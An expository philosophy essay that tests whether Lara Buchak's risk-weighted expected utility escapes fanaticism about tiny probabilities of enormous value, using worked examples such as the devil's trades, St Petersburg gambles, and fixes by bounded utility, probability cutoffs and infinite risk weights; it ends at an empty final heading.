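# Does Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility avoid fanaticism about tiny probabilities of enormous value?

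## Risk-weighted expected utility and the test for fanaticism

Decision theory studies how to choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. Under its standard rule, expected utility theory (EU), you assign each possible outcome a number for how good it is (its utility), multiply each utility by the outcome's probability, and prefer the option with the largest sum. This rule gives troubling results when the choice is between a certain, moderate good and a tiny chance of an enormous one. Kosonen gives an example in *Tiny probabilities of great value*. Charity A will certainly save one life. Charity Z has a probability of 10^-26 of saving an octillion lives (10^27) and otherwise saves nobody. If every life counts the same, Z saves ten lives on average, so a donor who follows EU gives to Z and almost certainly saves nobody, when giving to A would have saved one person.

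A gamble like Z, with a very small chance of a very large payoff and otherwise nothing, is a long shot. If utility has no upper limit, EU favours some long shot over any sure good, however small the chance. The proof takes two lines:

1. Let the sure good have utility v, and let the long shot pay off with probability p. Since utility has no upper limit, some finite payoff has a utility V greater than v/p.
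2. The expected utility of that long shot is pV, which is greater than v.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, give this argument in a footnote and add that a similar argument shows the converse, that an EU agent who can always find a long shot worth taking must have unbounded utility. Even philosophers who accept the conclusion tend to find it counterintuitive. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, imagines spending $2,000 either on bednets that will certainly prevent one death or on far-fetched physics research that might one day let blissful minds run for ever. EU can still rank the research higher when its chance of success is 1 in 10^100. Wilkinson defends that kind of verdict but admits that intuition is against it. Arguments for reducing the risk of human extinction often have a similar structure.

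A natural diagnosis is that EU does not allow for caution. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), the philosopher Lara Buchak set out a theory that does, risk-weighted expected utility (REU). It lets a rational agent give the worse outcomes of a gamble more weight than their probabilities alone would give them. This seems like it would stop a donor from giving to Charity Z.

### How risk weighting works

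One of Buchak's own illustrations is a trip to the beach. The weather will be cold (probability 0.2), warm (0.4) or hot (0.4), and the day will have utility 2, 3 or 6 accordingly. Under EU the trip is worth

(0.2)(2) + (0.4)(3) + (0.4)(6) = 4.

There is a second route to the same 4. Instead of looking at how likely each outcome is, look at how likely the agent is to get at least that much. She is certain of at least 2. With probability 0.8 (warm or hot) she gets at least 1 more, and with probability 0.4 (hot) she gets a further 3:

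2 + (0.8)(1) + (0.4)(3) = 4.

So far this is bookkeeping. Buchak's change is to let the agent weight each step up by a function of its probability, her risk function r, where EU insists on the probability itself. Suppose r(p) = p². Then 0.8 becomes 0.64, 0.4 becomes 0.16, and the trip is worth

2 + (0.64)(1) + (0.16)(3) = 3.12.

The beach has lost more than a fifth of its value, though the forecast is the same and she would enjoy each kind of day exactly as much as before. The loss is easier to follow if one works out how much weight each kind of weather ends up with:

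| Weather | Utility | Probability | Weight when r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 2 | 0.2 | 0.36 |
| Warm | 3 | 0.4 | 0.48 |
| Hot | 6 | 0.4 | 0.16 |

Warm and hot days are equally likely, yet the warm day gets three times the weight of the hot one. An outcome's weight depends on its place in the order from worst to best as well as its probability, so economists call such rules rank-dependent.

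For a gamble with outcomes x₁ to xₙ, listed from worst to best, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the general rule is

REU = u(x₁) + r(p₂ + … + pₙ)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(p₃ + … + pₙ)[u(x₃) − u(x₂)] + … + r(pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

The formula is older than Buchak's book. Easwaran (2026) points out in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* that it is formally identical to the "anticipated utility" that the economist John Quiggin introduced in 1982. Quiggin's theory was meant to describe how people actually choose, while Buchak's is about how they may rationally choose.

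The risk function has to meet three conditions. First, r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1, so an impossible gain counts for nothing and a certain one counts in full. Second, r is strictly increasing, so a more probable gain always gets more weight than a less probable one. Third, r is continuous. Easwaran traces the second condition to Buchak's picture of rational choice as taking means to one's ends. If one outcome of a gamble gets better and the others stay the same, the gamble ought to get better, but an agent whose risk function had a flat stretch would sometimes be indifferent to the improvement. Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, requires only that r never decrease. Under the strict version, every positive probability, however tiny, gets some positive weight, whereas under the looser one an agent could give the tiniest probabilities no weight at all.

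Within these limits, the shape of r is up to the agent. If r is convex, so that a gain loses proportionally more weight the less probable it is, she is risk-avoidant. If r is concave, as with r(p) = √p, she is risk-inclined. If r(p) = p, the formula reduces to EU and she is, in Buchak's phrase, globally neutral. Buchak illustrates this with a choice between a dull job, with a certain utility of 4, and a risky start-up, which might have a utility of 1 (probability 0.2), 4 (0.5), 6 (0.29) or 7 (0.01). The start-up's value is 4.01 for the neutral agent, 3.10 for the agent with r(p) = p² and 4.88 for the agent with r(p) = √p. The three agree on every probability and utility, but the risk-avoidant agent takes the dull job and the other two take the start-up. On Buchak's view, none of them is making a mistake.

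Buchak's theory cannot make fanaticism irrational for everyone, because it permits global neutrality, and for a globally neutral agent REU is the same as EU. If such an agent has unbounded utility, she will favour the same long shots as under EU. At most, the theory might allow a risk-avoidant agent to turn them down.

### Risk as a separate attitude

EU explains an aversion to gambling by the shape of a person's utility function. If someone who follows EU prefers $50 for sure to a coin flip between $100 and nothing, she must get more utility from the first $50 than from the second. Her utility function is concave, meaning that each extra dollar adds less than the last. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak argues that this explanation treats two different kinds of people as the same. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as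 the first, but he would rather be sure of something than risk ending up with nothing. Both take the $50, so EU has to give both a concave utility function. That seems to misdescribe Bob, whose caution concerns the gamble as a whole and has nothing to do with how much he likes money.

Bob's kind of caution seems reasonable. *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (Pettigrew 2022) gives the example of Sheila, a birdwatcher who gets the same amount of pleasure from every new species, whether it is her first or her two-hundredth. At one reserve she will certainly see 49 new species. At another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. EU favours the second reserve, 50 to 49. Yet few people would call her irrational for choosing the first, and we can't explain her choice by saying that later birds matter less to her, since by stipulation they don't. REU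 can account for her choice because it values the risky reserve at 100 × r(1/2), which is less than 49 whenever r(1/2) is below 0.49. With r(p) = p², the risky reserve is worth 25.

Defenders of EU have two replies. They can redescribe the outcomes, so that seeing no birds after passing up 49 includes a painful disappointment, or they can insist Sheila is irrational after all. Buchak thinks neither reply works in general, and part of the case for an alternative is that EU can't fit some common preferences with any utility function. The economist Maurice Allais gave the best-known examples. Offered a 10% chance of $5 million or an 11% chance of $1 million, most people take the first. Offered $1 million for sure or a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, most take the sure million. If nothing has utility 0, the first choice requires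 that 0.1 × u($5m) exceed 0.11 × u($1m), and the second requires the reverse. REU allows both choices. Let $1 million have utility 1 and $5 million utility 2, with r(p) = p². The first two gambles then have REUs of 0.02 and 0.0121, while the sure million has an REU of 1 and the gamble offered against it has an REU of 0.9901.

REU changes what "utility" means. Many philosophers who use EU treat utility as whatever quantity an agent's preferences show her to be maximising on average, so it includes any caution she has. In REU, utility measures how good an outcome is, and the risk function represents the agent's caution. We need not assume that either can be read directly from the mind. Buchak's representation theorem shows that if an agent's preferences obey certain axioms, they fix one probability function, one risk function and one utility function, apart from the choice of a zero and a unit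 for utility. Buchak infers differences in utility only from tradeoffs between gambles that put the states of the world in the same order from worst to best. Each state has the same rank in all of these gambles, so its rank cannot distort the comparison.

An agent can therefore be risk-averse about utility itself. By definition, an expected utility maximizer is indifferent between 50 units of utility for sure and an even chance of 25 or 75. An agent with r(p) = p² values the gamble at 25 + (0.25)(50) = 37.5, so she takes the 50. It also follows that whether utility is unbounded depends on how good outcomes can be, regardless of the agent's attitude to risk. If utility is moral value, and each further life saved adds as much as the one before, then utility has no upper limit even for a very risk-averse donor.

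### What counts as fanaticism

The test needs exact terms. In each definition below, a payoff with probability p means that payoff with probability p and otherwise nothing.

- **Fanaticism:** for any finite good x and any positive probability p, there is a finite good y such that y with probability p is better than x for sure.
- **Negative fanaticism:** for any finite harm x and any positive probability p, there is a finite harm y such that x for sure is better than y with probability p.
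- **Timidity:** however strictly one defines a "slight" fall in probability, there is a finite good x, and there are positive probabilities p and q with q only slightly lower than p, such that x with probability p is no worse than y with probability q for every finite y.

Under the first definition, fanaticism means that for any sure good and any probability above zero, however small, some finite payoff is large enough that a gamble offering it at that probability beats the sure good. The payoff can depend on the sure good and the probability, so fanaticism does not require every long shot to beat every sure thing. Because the payoff is finite, the condition is distinct from the worry behind Pascal's wager, which involves infinite value.

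Beckstead and Thomas call the first condition "recklessness", partly because writers have used "fanaticism" for several other things. They note that Wilkinson's "fanaticism" is nearly the same condition. Wilkinson's version is a little stronger because it covers any three outcomes whose differences in value are in the right proportions, even if the worst already contains a great many happy lives. Beckstead and Thomas instead measure gains from a fixed baseline. The difference hardly matters for REU, since shifting or stretching the utility scale doesn't change any ranking.

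Timidity belongs in the list because REU can avoid fanaticism only by being timid. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a dying man with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and barely lowers the probability. After 50,000 trades the man has less than one chance in 10^21 of an unimaginably long life, and he dies that night. If he was right to accept every trade, and if "better than" is transitive (when A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C), then the last ticket was better than the first, and the same reasoning with other goods and other odds leads to fanaticism in general. A theory must therefore be fanatical, timid or non-transitive. REU ranks gambles by a single number,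 so it is transitive. An agent who follows REU and avoids fanaticism must therefore be timid, which means that at some point in such a sequence she refuses a slightly less probable prize, however much bigger it is.

There is some reason to expect that a risk-avoidant agent could do this, because her risk function shrinks the weight of unlikely good outcomes, and shrinks it proportionally more the less likely they are. With r(p) = p², an even chance of a gain keeps half of its weight, a one-in-a-hundred chance keeps a hundredth, and a one-in-a-million chance keeps a millionth. Some convex functions shrink the weight much less. With r(p) = (p + p²)/2, a gain always keeps at least half of its weight, and a donor with that function still gives to Charity Z. But r(p) = p^1.5, which is about the level of caution that Pettigrew describes as moderate, reduces the value of Z from ten lives to a trillionth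 of a life. With r(p) = p², the chance of 10^-26 has a weight of 10^-52, so Z is worth 10^-25 of a life and the donor gives to Charity A.

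## Applying the test when utility has no limit

The donor with r(p) = p² gives to Charity A because Charity Z wouldn't save enough lives if it succeeded. Suppose Z's probability stays at 10^-26, but the number of lives it might save rises from 10^27 to 10^53. The donor still gives that probability a weight of 10^-52, so the new charity is worth ten lives to her, and she chooses it over the certain rescue of one person.

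Beckstead and Thomas show that every agent who follows REU will do the same for some payoff, provided her utility is unbounded above. The proof is nearly as short as the one for EU:

1. Let getting nothing have utility 0. A payoff y with probability p then has a risk-weighted expected utility of r(p)u(y).
2. Since r(0) = 0 and r is strictly increasing, r(p) is above zero whenever p is.
3. Take any sure good x. Since utility has no upper limit, some finite y has a utility greater than u(x)/r(p).
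4. For that y, r(p)u(y) is greater than u(x), so the long shot is better than the sure good.

This holds however risk-averse the agent is. An agent far more cautious than our donor might have the risk function r(p) = p × e^(1 − 1/p), which is convex and meets all three conditions on a risk function. It gives a one-in-a-million chance a weight of about 10^-434,300, yet at those odds a payoff with a utility of 10^434,301 still beats one sure unit. The weight depends only on the probability, not on the payoff, so if it is above zero, some finite payoff is large enough to beat the sure unit.

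Under EU, a cautious agent could avoid fanaticism by having a utility function that levels off towards a ceiling. REU represents caution outside the utility function, so, as Beckstead and Thomas put it, "not even extreme levels of risk aversion suffice for timidity."

The same thing happens when the uncertainty is about morality. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, imagines an agent who is 99.999% confident in a moderate moral theory and gives the remaining 0.001% to a fanatical one. The moderate theory scores a modest act at 10 and a drastic act at 5. The fanatical theory scores them at 5 and 1,000,000. The drastic act has the higher expected score, about 15 to 10. With r(p) = p², the drastic act's score drops to about 5.0001 while the modest act's stays very close to 10, so the modest act wins. But the drastic act would win again if the fanatical theory scored it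 above roughly 50 billion. Baker concludes that REU stays fanatical unless the risk function gives small probabilities zero weight.

### What caution does to the price

Risk aversion does change how large the payoff has to be. To beat one sure unit of utility, a long shot with probability p must pay more than 1/r(p):

| Probability | EU | r(p) = p^1.5 | r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
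| 1 in a million | 10^6 | 10^9 | 10^12 |
| 10^-26 | 10^26 | 10^39 | 10^52 |

The agent with r(p) = p² demands a larger payoff than an EU agent does, and the ratio grows as the probability shrinks. She demands a hundred times as much at one in a hundred and a million times as much at one in a million. If nobody ever offers her more than 10^27 units, she can turn down every gamble with a 10^-26 chance of winning. She is still fanatical, because the definition concerns what she would prefer if the payoff were large enough.

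The larger payoff that a risk-avoidant agent requires matters more when bigger promises are less believable. In Pascal's mugging, a stranger promises you an astronomical amount of value in return for your wallet, which we can take to be worth one unit. If you give him a one-in-a-trillion chance of delivering whatever he promises, then with r(p) = p² he only has to promise more than 10^24 units to get the wallet. Suppose instead that your confidence falls as the promise grows, so that a promise of V units has a probability of V^-0.6. Under EU the offer is worth V^0.4, which grows without limit, so you give up the wallet if the promise is large enough. With r(p) = p² the offer is worth V^-0.2, which shrinks as V grows, so no promise above one unit is large enough. The proof still holds, because it keeps the probability fixed while the payoff rises, but the example shows that a risk-avoidant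 agent can resist some sequences of ever-larger offers that an EU agent can't.

### The St Petersburg gamble

The best-known gamble that ties larger payoffs to smaller probabilities is the St Petersburg gamble, which the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli introduced in 1713. Toss a fair coin until it lands heads. If that takes n tosses, you win 2^n units of utility. Three times in four you win no more than 4 units, yet the gamble's expected utility is

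(1/2)(2) + (1/4)(4) + (1/8)(8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which is infinite. An EU agent would give up any finite good to play.

Now let r(p) = p². The player is certain of 2 units. She has a 1/2 chance of at least 2 more, a 1/4 chance of a further 4, a 1/8 chance of a further 8, and so on. Squaring those chances gives

2 + (1/4)(2) + (1/16)(4) + (1/64)(8) + … = 2 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 3.

That seems like a sensible price for the gamble. With r(p) = p^1.5 it comes to about 4.4. But the result depends on the prizes. If they are 4^n in place of 2^n, the same agent with r(p) = p² gets

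4 + (1/4)(12) + (1/16)(48) + (1/64)(192) + … = 4 + 3 + 3 + 3 + …,

and the value is infinite again. We can do this to any strictly increasing risk function by making each step up in the prizes large enough to cancel the shrinking of its weight.

The move has a precedent. Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolaus's cousin, tried to resolve the paradox in the original gamble, whose prizes were in money, by arguing that each extra coin adds less utility than the last. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, the economist Karl Menger pointed out in 1934 that larger prizes bring the paradox back. Buchak notes in *Risk and Rationality* that they also bring it back under her own rule.

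Commentators disagree about what Buchak concludes from this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes her to be committed to the view that some probabilities are too small to make any difference. Beckstead and Thomas say she suggests something of that kind "without endorsement". Their reading fits the formal theory better. An agent who gave no weight to tiny chances of gain would sometimes be indifferent to an improvement, which a strict dominance axiom in Buchak's representation theorem rules out. Buchak also does not rely on a limit to utility. Baker reports her saying that such a limit "seems ad hoc".

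### Rare harms

Risk weighting has the opposite effect on rare harms. Suppose a gamble brings a harm of size h with probability p and otherwise changes nothing. Its worst outcome has utility −h, and with probability 1 − p the agent does better than that by h. Its value is therefore

−h + r(1 − p)h = −[1 − r(1 − p)]h,

so the harm has a weight of 1 − r(1 − p). A convex risk function never gives a probability more than its own value, which means that r(1 − p) is at most 1 − p and the harm's weight is at least p. With r(p) = p² the weight is 2p − p², or about 2p when p is small. A one-in-a-million chance of a gain then gets a weight of a millionth of a millionth, while a one-in-a-million chance of a harm gets about two millionths.

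If utility is unbounded below, negative fanaticism follows. A harm with probability p gets a weight above zero, so for any sure harm, some finite harm at probability p is worse. That finite harm doesn't have to be as large for a risk-avoidant agent as for an EU agent. To avoid a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, an EU agent accepts one sure unit of harm only if the disaster is worse than a million units. The threshold is about 667,000 units with r(p) = p^1.5 and about 500,000 with r(p) = p².

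To the donor with r(p) = p², a 10^-26 chance of losing an octillion lives is as bad as losing twenty lives for certain. She won't give up one life for a 10^-26 chance of saving an octillion, but she will give up nineteen to remove a 10^-26 chance of losing them. The two choices differ because in the first the octillion will almost certainly die whatever she does, and in the second they will almost certainly live. REU has no fixed reference point for counting gains and losses. It gives the improbable outcome little weight in the first case because that outcome is the best one, and extra weight in the second because it is the worst.

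A defender of REU could reply that the utility of harms has a lower limit. Beckstead and Thomas find this even less plausible than an upper limit on the utility of goods, since further years of a bad life don't seem to become less bad as they add up. They also note that an agent without such a lower limit would have to be extremely risk-seeking about harms to escape negative fanaticism, which is the opposite of what a risk-avoidant agent wants.

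The asymmetry matters for gambles that mix unlimited gains with unlimited losses. In the Pasadena game, a variant of the St Petersburg gamble, a coin is tossed until it lands heads. If the first head comes on toss n, the player wins 2^n/n units of utility if n is odd and loses that amount if n is even. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives the series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, which can add up to any total depending on the order of its terms, so the game has no expected utility. Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, argues that our evidence about the distant future may support a similar distribution over its total value. If so, someone who simply maximises expected value can't rank any of her options. He considers, without endorsing it, the reply that risk-weighted theories could handle such gambles, given "the right profile of risk aversion and risk seeking".

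A convex risk function is the wrong shape here, because it gives less weight to the best outcomes and more to the worst. With r(p) = p², the weighted gains in the Pasadena game have a finite sum. The losses don't, because even when weighted by their plain probabilities they add up to 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/6 + …, which grows without limit, and risk-avoidance gives them more weight still. So the agent can evaluate the game, but only as infinitely bad.

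### Dominance and infinite payoffs

Beckstead and Thomas derive two further problems for fanatical theories without assuming EU. One is a clash between two principles that are hard to give up. According to *outcome-outcome dominance*, prospect A is at least as good as prospect B if A turns out at least as well as B whatever happens. According to *prospect-outcome dominance*, A is better than B if A is better than every outcome B could have.

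To produce the clash, they build a generalised St Petersburg gamble. With r(p) = p², for example, the construction could start with a sure payoff of 1. Fanaticism guarantees that some payoff at probability 1/2 is better than this, and 5 is enough, since its risk-weighted value is 5/4. A payoff of 81 at probability 1/4 is better than a sure 5, since 81/16 is more than 5, and a payoff of 5,185 at probability 1/8 is better than a sure 81. Continuing without end gives gamble A, which pays 5 with probability 1/2, 81 with probability 1/4, 5,185 with probability 1/8, and so on.

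A gamble that pays 81 with probability 1/4 and otherwise nothing is better than a sure 5. By outcome-outcome dominance, A is at least as good as that gamble, so A is also better than a sure 5. The same reasoning shows that A is better than a sure 81, a sure 5,185 and every other prize it could pay. By prospect-outcome dominance, A must then be better than itself, which is impossible. If you and a friend held tickets for two independent gambles like A, you would rather keep your unplayed ticket than swap it for your friend's winnings, whatever they were, even though your ticket was no better than your friend's.

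REU implies nearly every step of this argument. Transitivity and outcome-outcome dominance are among Buchak's axioms, and fanaticism follows from her formula once utility is unbounded. The only premise left to reject is prospect-outcome dominance. A defender of REU might avoid rejecting it by declining to rank gambles like A, which has infinitely many outcomes, because Buchak's representation theorem covers only gambles with finitely many. The two principles can't conflict under REU for finite gambles, since no such gamble is worth more than its best outcome. But this restriction doesn't affect the proof of fanaticism, which needs only two outcomes.

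I think this is hard to sustain.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by Alan Hájek and Harris Nover using versions of the St Petersburg gamble that stop after ten tosses, eleven tosses and so on. REU can rank each of these because it is finite. With prizes of 4^n and r(p) = p², each extra toss eventually adds about 3 units to the gamble's REU. Unless dominance fails for infinite gambles, the full gamble is at least as good as every shortened one, so it beats any sure finite payoff. A theory that can't rank the full gamble also has trouble ranking any option that carries any chance of leading to such a gamble.

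The other problem concerns infinite payoffs, such as an endless happy life. Beckstead and Thomas argue that a fanatical agent must prefer any chance, however small, of an infinite payoff to any finite good for sure. For any sure finite good x and any probability p above zero, fanaticism implies that some finite payoff y with probability p is better than x. An infinite payoff is better than y, so outcome-outcome dominance implies that the infinite payoff with probability p is at least as good as y with probability p. Transitivity then implies that the infinite payoff with probability p is better than x.

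REU again satisfies the principles about choice, and the argument's only other premise is that an infinite payoff is better than a finite one. But adding such a payoff violates another of Buchak's axioms, small event continuity. If gamble f is better than gamble g, the axiom requires f to stay better when we change g to give any chosen outcome on a sufficiently improbable event. A fanatical agent violates this axiom when the chosen outcome is an infinite payoff, because no event is improbable enough to keep f better. A defender of REU must therefore drop the axiom or deny that infinite payoffs are possible, and Beckstead and Thomas think that current cosmology makes this denial difficult.

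The problem remains even with more precise infinite numbers. On the usual treatment, the St Petersburg gamble and a one-half chance of playing it have the same infinite value. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) proposes a finer scale on which a chance p of playing is worth p times the whole gamble. This lets us compare infinite prospects with each other, but any positive fraction of an infinite value on this scale still exceeds every finite value. Replacing p with r(p) makes the value of the chance smaller, but it is still infinite.

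Beckstead and Thomas extend the result to agents who can only alter the odds. If infinite payoffs are possible, a higher chance of one is always better than a lower chance, whatever finite good comes with the lower chance. Their argument uses a version of the sure-thing principle, which says roughly that what two gambles have in common shouldn't affect the choice between them. This principle doesn't hold in general under REU, which is how REU permits the Allais preferences. But Beckstead and Thomas need only a simple case in which the relevant events have the same order from worst to best under both gambles, and the principle still holds there under REU.

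They illustrate the result with a civilisation that has reached the limits of technology. Its people are nearly certain, correctly, that nobody can achieve an infinite payoff, and they can spend their resources either on an extremely good but finite utopia or on research into infinite payoffs. If they prefer any chance of an infinite payoff to the utopia, they will probably spend nearly everything on the research, and continue as their hopes fade, until they are completely certain it will fail. A convex risk function would not stop them, because the weight of the remaining chance would shrink but never reach zero.

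## Changes that would make the theory pass, and what each costs

A version of REU avoids fanaticism only if someone who follows it refuses at least one of the devil's trades. Deal n gives the dying man 10^n years with probability 0.999^n. If each year adds one unit of utility and r(p) = p², each deal is worth 10 × 0.999², or about 9.98, times as much as the one before, so a man who follows REU accepts all 50,000 trades. He values the last deal at more than 10^49,956 certain years.

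A far more cautious agent may stop sooner and still be fanatical. With the risk function p × e^(1 − 1/p), she takes 7,737 deals and refuses the next because it offers only ten times as many years, though she would accept it for a hundred times as many. If the devil raises his prizes fast enough, he can lead her to any probability above zero, however small. To avoid this, she has to be timid, meaning there is some trade she would refuse no matter how large the prize.

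Three changes would make REU timid: a ceiling on utility, zero weight for the smallest probabilities, and infinite weight on the worst outcome. In the versions worked out below, the man stops at very different points:

| Version of REU | Last deal taken | Years on the ticket | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbounded utility, r(p) = p² | 50,000 | 10^50,000 | below 10^-21 |
| Utility with a ceiling, r(p) = p² | 5 | 100,000 | 0.995 |
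| No weight for chances up to 0.00001 | 11,507 | 10^11,507 | just over 0.00001 |
| Infinite weight on the worst outcome | none | 1 | 1 |

### A ceiling on utility

Suppose that x years have utility x/(x + 100), which rises with every year but never reaches 1. With r(p) = p², deal 4 is worth 0.9822, deal 5 is worth 0.9891 and deal 6 is worth 0.9880. The agent takes deal 5 and refuses deal 6, a million years with probability 0.994. She would refuse any number of years at those odds, because the probability has a weight of 0.9881 and the prize can't be worth more than that, which is less than the value of deal 5.

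The ceiling accounts for nearly all of this result. An EU agent with the same utility function also takes deal 5 and refuses deal 6, and a risk-inclined agent with r(p) = √p stops one deal later. Because REU keeps caution out of the utility function, a follower of Buchak who adopts a ceiling has to claim that there is a limit to how good things can get.

That claim is somewhat plausible for the years of a single life. Beckstead and Thomas cite Bernard Williams as its classic defender there, though they are sceptical. It is much harder to believe about the number of people saved. Barrett (2024), in *In Defence of Moderation*, argues that if happy lives have value, each must add as much as the last, because any other view would be morally arbitrary. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, adds that if the value of a population is the sum of its members' well-being, a theory with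 bounded utility can recommend prospects that are better for no one and worse for some.

A ceiling also distorts choices that involve no tiny probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas suppose that 10^10 extra years of happy life would bring someone very close to the limit. They then compare two bets on a fair coin:

- **Bet A:** 10^10 happy years on heads, an hour of misery on tails.
- **Bet B:** 10^80 happy years on heads, an hour and one second of misery on tails.

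Near the limit, the extra years in B can add less utility than the extra second of misery takes away, so the theory ranks A above B. A strongly risk-seeking risk function could reverse this ranking, but an agent with that function would gamble far too readily in ordinary life.

Barrett describes a case that seems worse than fanaticism. You are almost certain that the world contains 10^10 people, but there is a 10^-18 chance that you are alone in it. One option adds 10^60 happy lives if the world is big, and the other adds one happy life if you are alone. If 10^10 lives are close enough to the ceiling on utility, the theory prefers the second option, which offers only a tiny chance of a tiny gain. Risk-avoidance strengthens this preference, because being alone is the worst outcome and r(p) = p² roughly doubles the weight of improving it.

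### Ignoring the smallest probabilities

Let utility be unbounded again, and let r(p) = 0 for probabilities up to 0.00001 and r(p) = p above that. The agent takes 11,507 deals. She refuses deal 11,508 because it would bring her chance of survival below 0.00001, where no prize has any weight.

This risk function isn't strictly increasing, and the agent sees no value in a free one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion lives. Beckstead and Thomas's repair, which they call tail discounting, gives probabilities below the cutoff an infinitesimal weight, above zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. A tiny chance of a benefit then breaks ties but never outweighs an ordinary difference. The repaired theory keeps Buchak's dominance axiom, and the agent still stops at the same deal.

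Both versions improve on an older proposal, which goes back to a 1714 letter by Nicolaus Bernoulli, to ignore every outcome whose own probability is small enough. That rule depends on how finely one divides the outcomes. An even chance of ten happy years becomes worthless if each slightly different way of living them counts as a separate outcome. REU avoids this because it applies r to the probability of getting at least a given amount.

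Neither version rules out long shots just above the cutoff. After 11,507 trades, the man has swapped a certain year of life for a gamble with a 99.999% chance of dying that night. Raising the cutoff would stop him sooner, but with a cutoff of one in a thousand, a donor would also have to ignore a one-in-two-thousand chance of saving a million people. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that any cutoff excludes all the objectionable long shots and nothing else. Close to the cutoff, the theory also gives enormous importance to tiny differences in probability. The man would rather have one second of life at deal 11,507's odds than any number of years at deal 11,508's.

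The cutoff doesn't affect rare harms, whose weight depends on how r behaves near 1. If r(p) = p near 1, the agent remains negatively fanatical. To avoid this, she needs a second cutoff, with r(p) = 1 for probabilities of 0.99999 and above. She then ignores every disaster whose chance is one in 100,000 or less, so she would accept a one-in-200,000 chance of a billion deaths in return for a penny.

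Baker presents a dilemma: REU either stays fanatical or faces three objections that other philosophers have raised against ignoring small probabilities:

- Isaacs objects that such theories treat a near-certain penny with a tiny chance of doom as if it were simply a penny.
- Kosonen objects that they either violate dominance or fall to a money pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss.
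- Cibinel objects that they either fail to avoid fanaticism after all or rank options in a circle.

These objections don't all have the same force against REU. Isaacs's example depends on the second cutoff. A cautious agent who is willing to remain negatively fanatical could drop that cutoff, ignoring tiny chances of gain but still taking tiny chances of disaster seriously. Kosonen's thesis describes one money pump as a difficult challenge. It exploits violations of independence, the principle that mixing two options with the same third option shouldn't reverse a preference between them. But ordinary REU also violates independence, as the Allais choices show, so Buchak's followers need an answer to such pumps with or without a cutoff.

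Cibinel's objection is more serious. REU can't rank options in a circle, so some fanaticism may survive, as an example of Barrett's shows. A charity will certainly save 1,000 lives, while a research project has a 10^-18 chance of producing 10^27 happy lives. With a cutoff at 0.00001, the agent gives to the charity. Now add a separate 1% chance that 10^27 happy lives will come about whatever she does. The project raises the chance of that outcome from 0.01 to 0.01 + 10^-18. Both probabilities are far above the cutoff, so the increase counts in full, as 10^9 lives, and she gives to the project.

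The same thing happens with r(p) = p². On its own, the project is worth a billionth of a life. With the 1% chance in the background, it adds (0.01 + 10^-18)² − 0.01², or about 2 × 10^-20, to the weight of the good outcome, making it worth about 20 million lives. Risk weighting discounts a small chance heavily when it is the only chance of a good outcome, but much less when it adds to a larger one.

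Barrett's preferred solution is to apply the cutoff to the difference an option makes compared with what would have happened anyway. The project then makes a difference with probability 10^-18 in both cases, and the agent gives to the charity in both. But this is no longer a version of REU, which evaluates each option by its own possible outcomes without comparing them to a baseline.

### Infinite weight on the worst outcome

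Easwaran generalises REU by letting the weights go to infinity, which Buchak's book does not do. One of his risk functions is −log(1 − p), which is 0 when p = 0 and grows without limit as p approaches 1. An agent with this function prefers whichever gamble has the better worst outcome. She compares the other outcomes, using finite weights, only if the worst outcomes are equally good. The worst outcome of the man's first ticket is one more year, and the worst outcome of deal 1 is death that night, so she refuses deal 1 however large the prize.

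An agent with an ordinary risk function can also refuse deal 1 if she is cautious enough. With r(p) = p^2302, she turns down a 0.999 chance of ten years but accepts a 0.999 chance of eleven. Easwaran points out that some finite risk function gives the same preference as the infinite one for any single comparison of two finite gambles. No finite function matches it across all comparisons.

The new rule violates two of the seven axioms in Buchak's representation theorem. It violates small event continuity because the agent prefers ten certain years of life to one, but prefers the one certain year if the ten come with any chance of immediate death, however small. It also violates preference richness, which requires that if improving one outcome of a gamble takes it from worse than a rival gamble to better, some value in between makes the two equally good. Suppose one ticket gives five years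 on heads and one on tails, while another gives three on heads and x on tails. The second ticket is better whenever x is above 1, even slightly. When x is 1, the tickets have the same worst outcome, and the first is better because it gives five years on heads instead of three. No value of x makes them equally good.

The other five axioms survive:

- **Ordering:** the agent can rank any two gambles, and her ranking is transitive.
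- **Statewise dominance:** a gamble that is never worse, and sometimes better, is better.
- **Strong comparative probability:** her choices reveal a consistent view of which events are more likely.
- **The comonotonic Archimedean axiom and comonotonic tradeoff consistency:** these two make it possible to measure differences in utility.

Ordering is preserved only if one position in the ranking of outcomes has infinite weight. Easwaran's rule therefore stays closer to Buchak's theory than the traditional maximin rule does, since it counts every improvement, while maximin considers only the worst outcome.

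It passes the test for fanaticism only because the test compares long shots with certainties. Suppose the man begins with the ticket for deal 1. Every later ticket has the same worst outcome, so his choice depends only on finite weights, and with −log(1 − p) he takes all 49,999 remaining deals. A donor with this risk function gives to a charity that is certain to save one life. But real charities always have some chance of saving nobody, and she would then prefer a 10^-26 chance of a large enough prize. Her attitude to harm is also extreme, since she would accept the certain loss of one life to remove a 10^-26 chance of losing two.

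### What timidity costs in general

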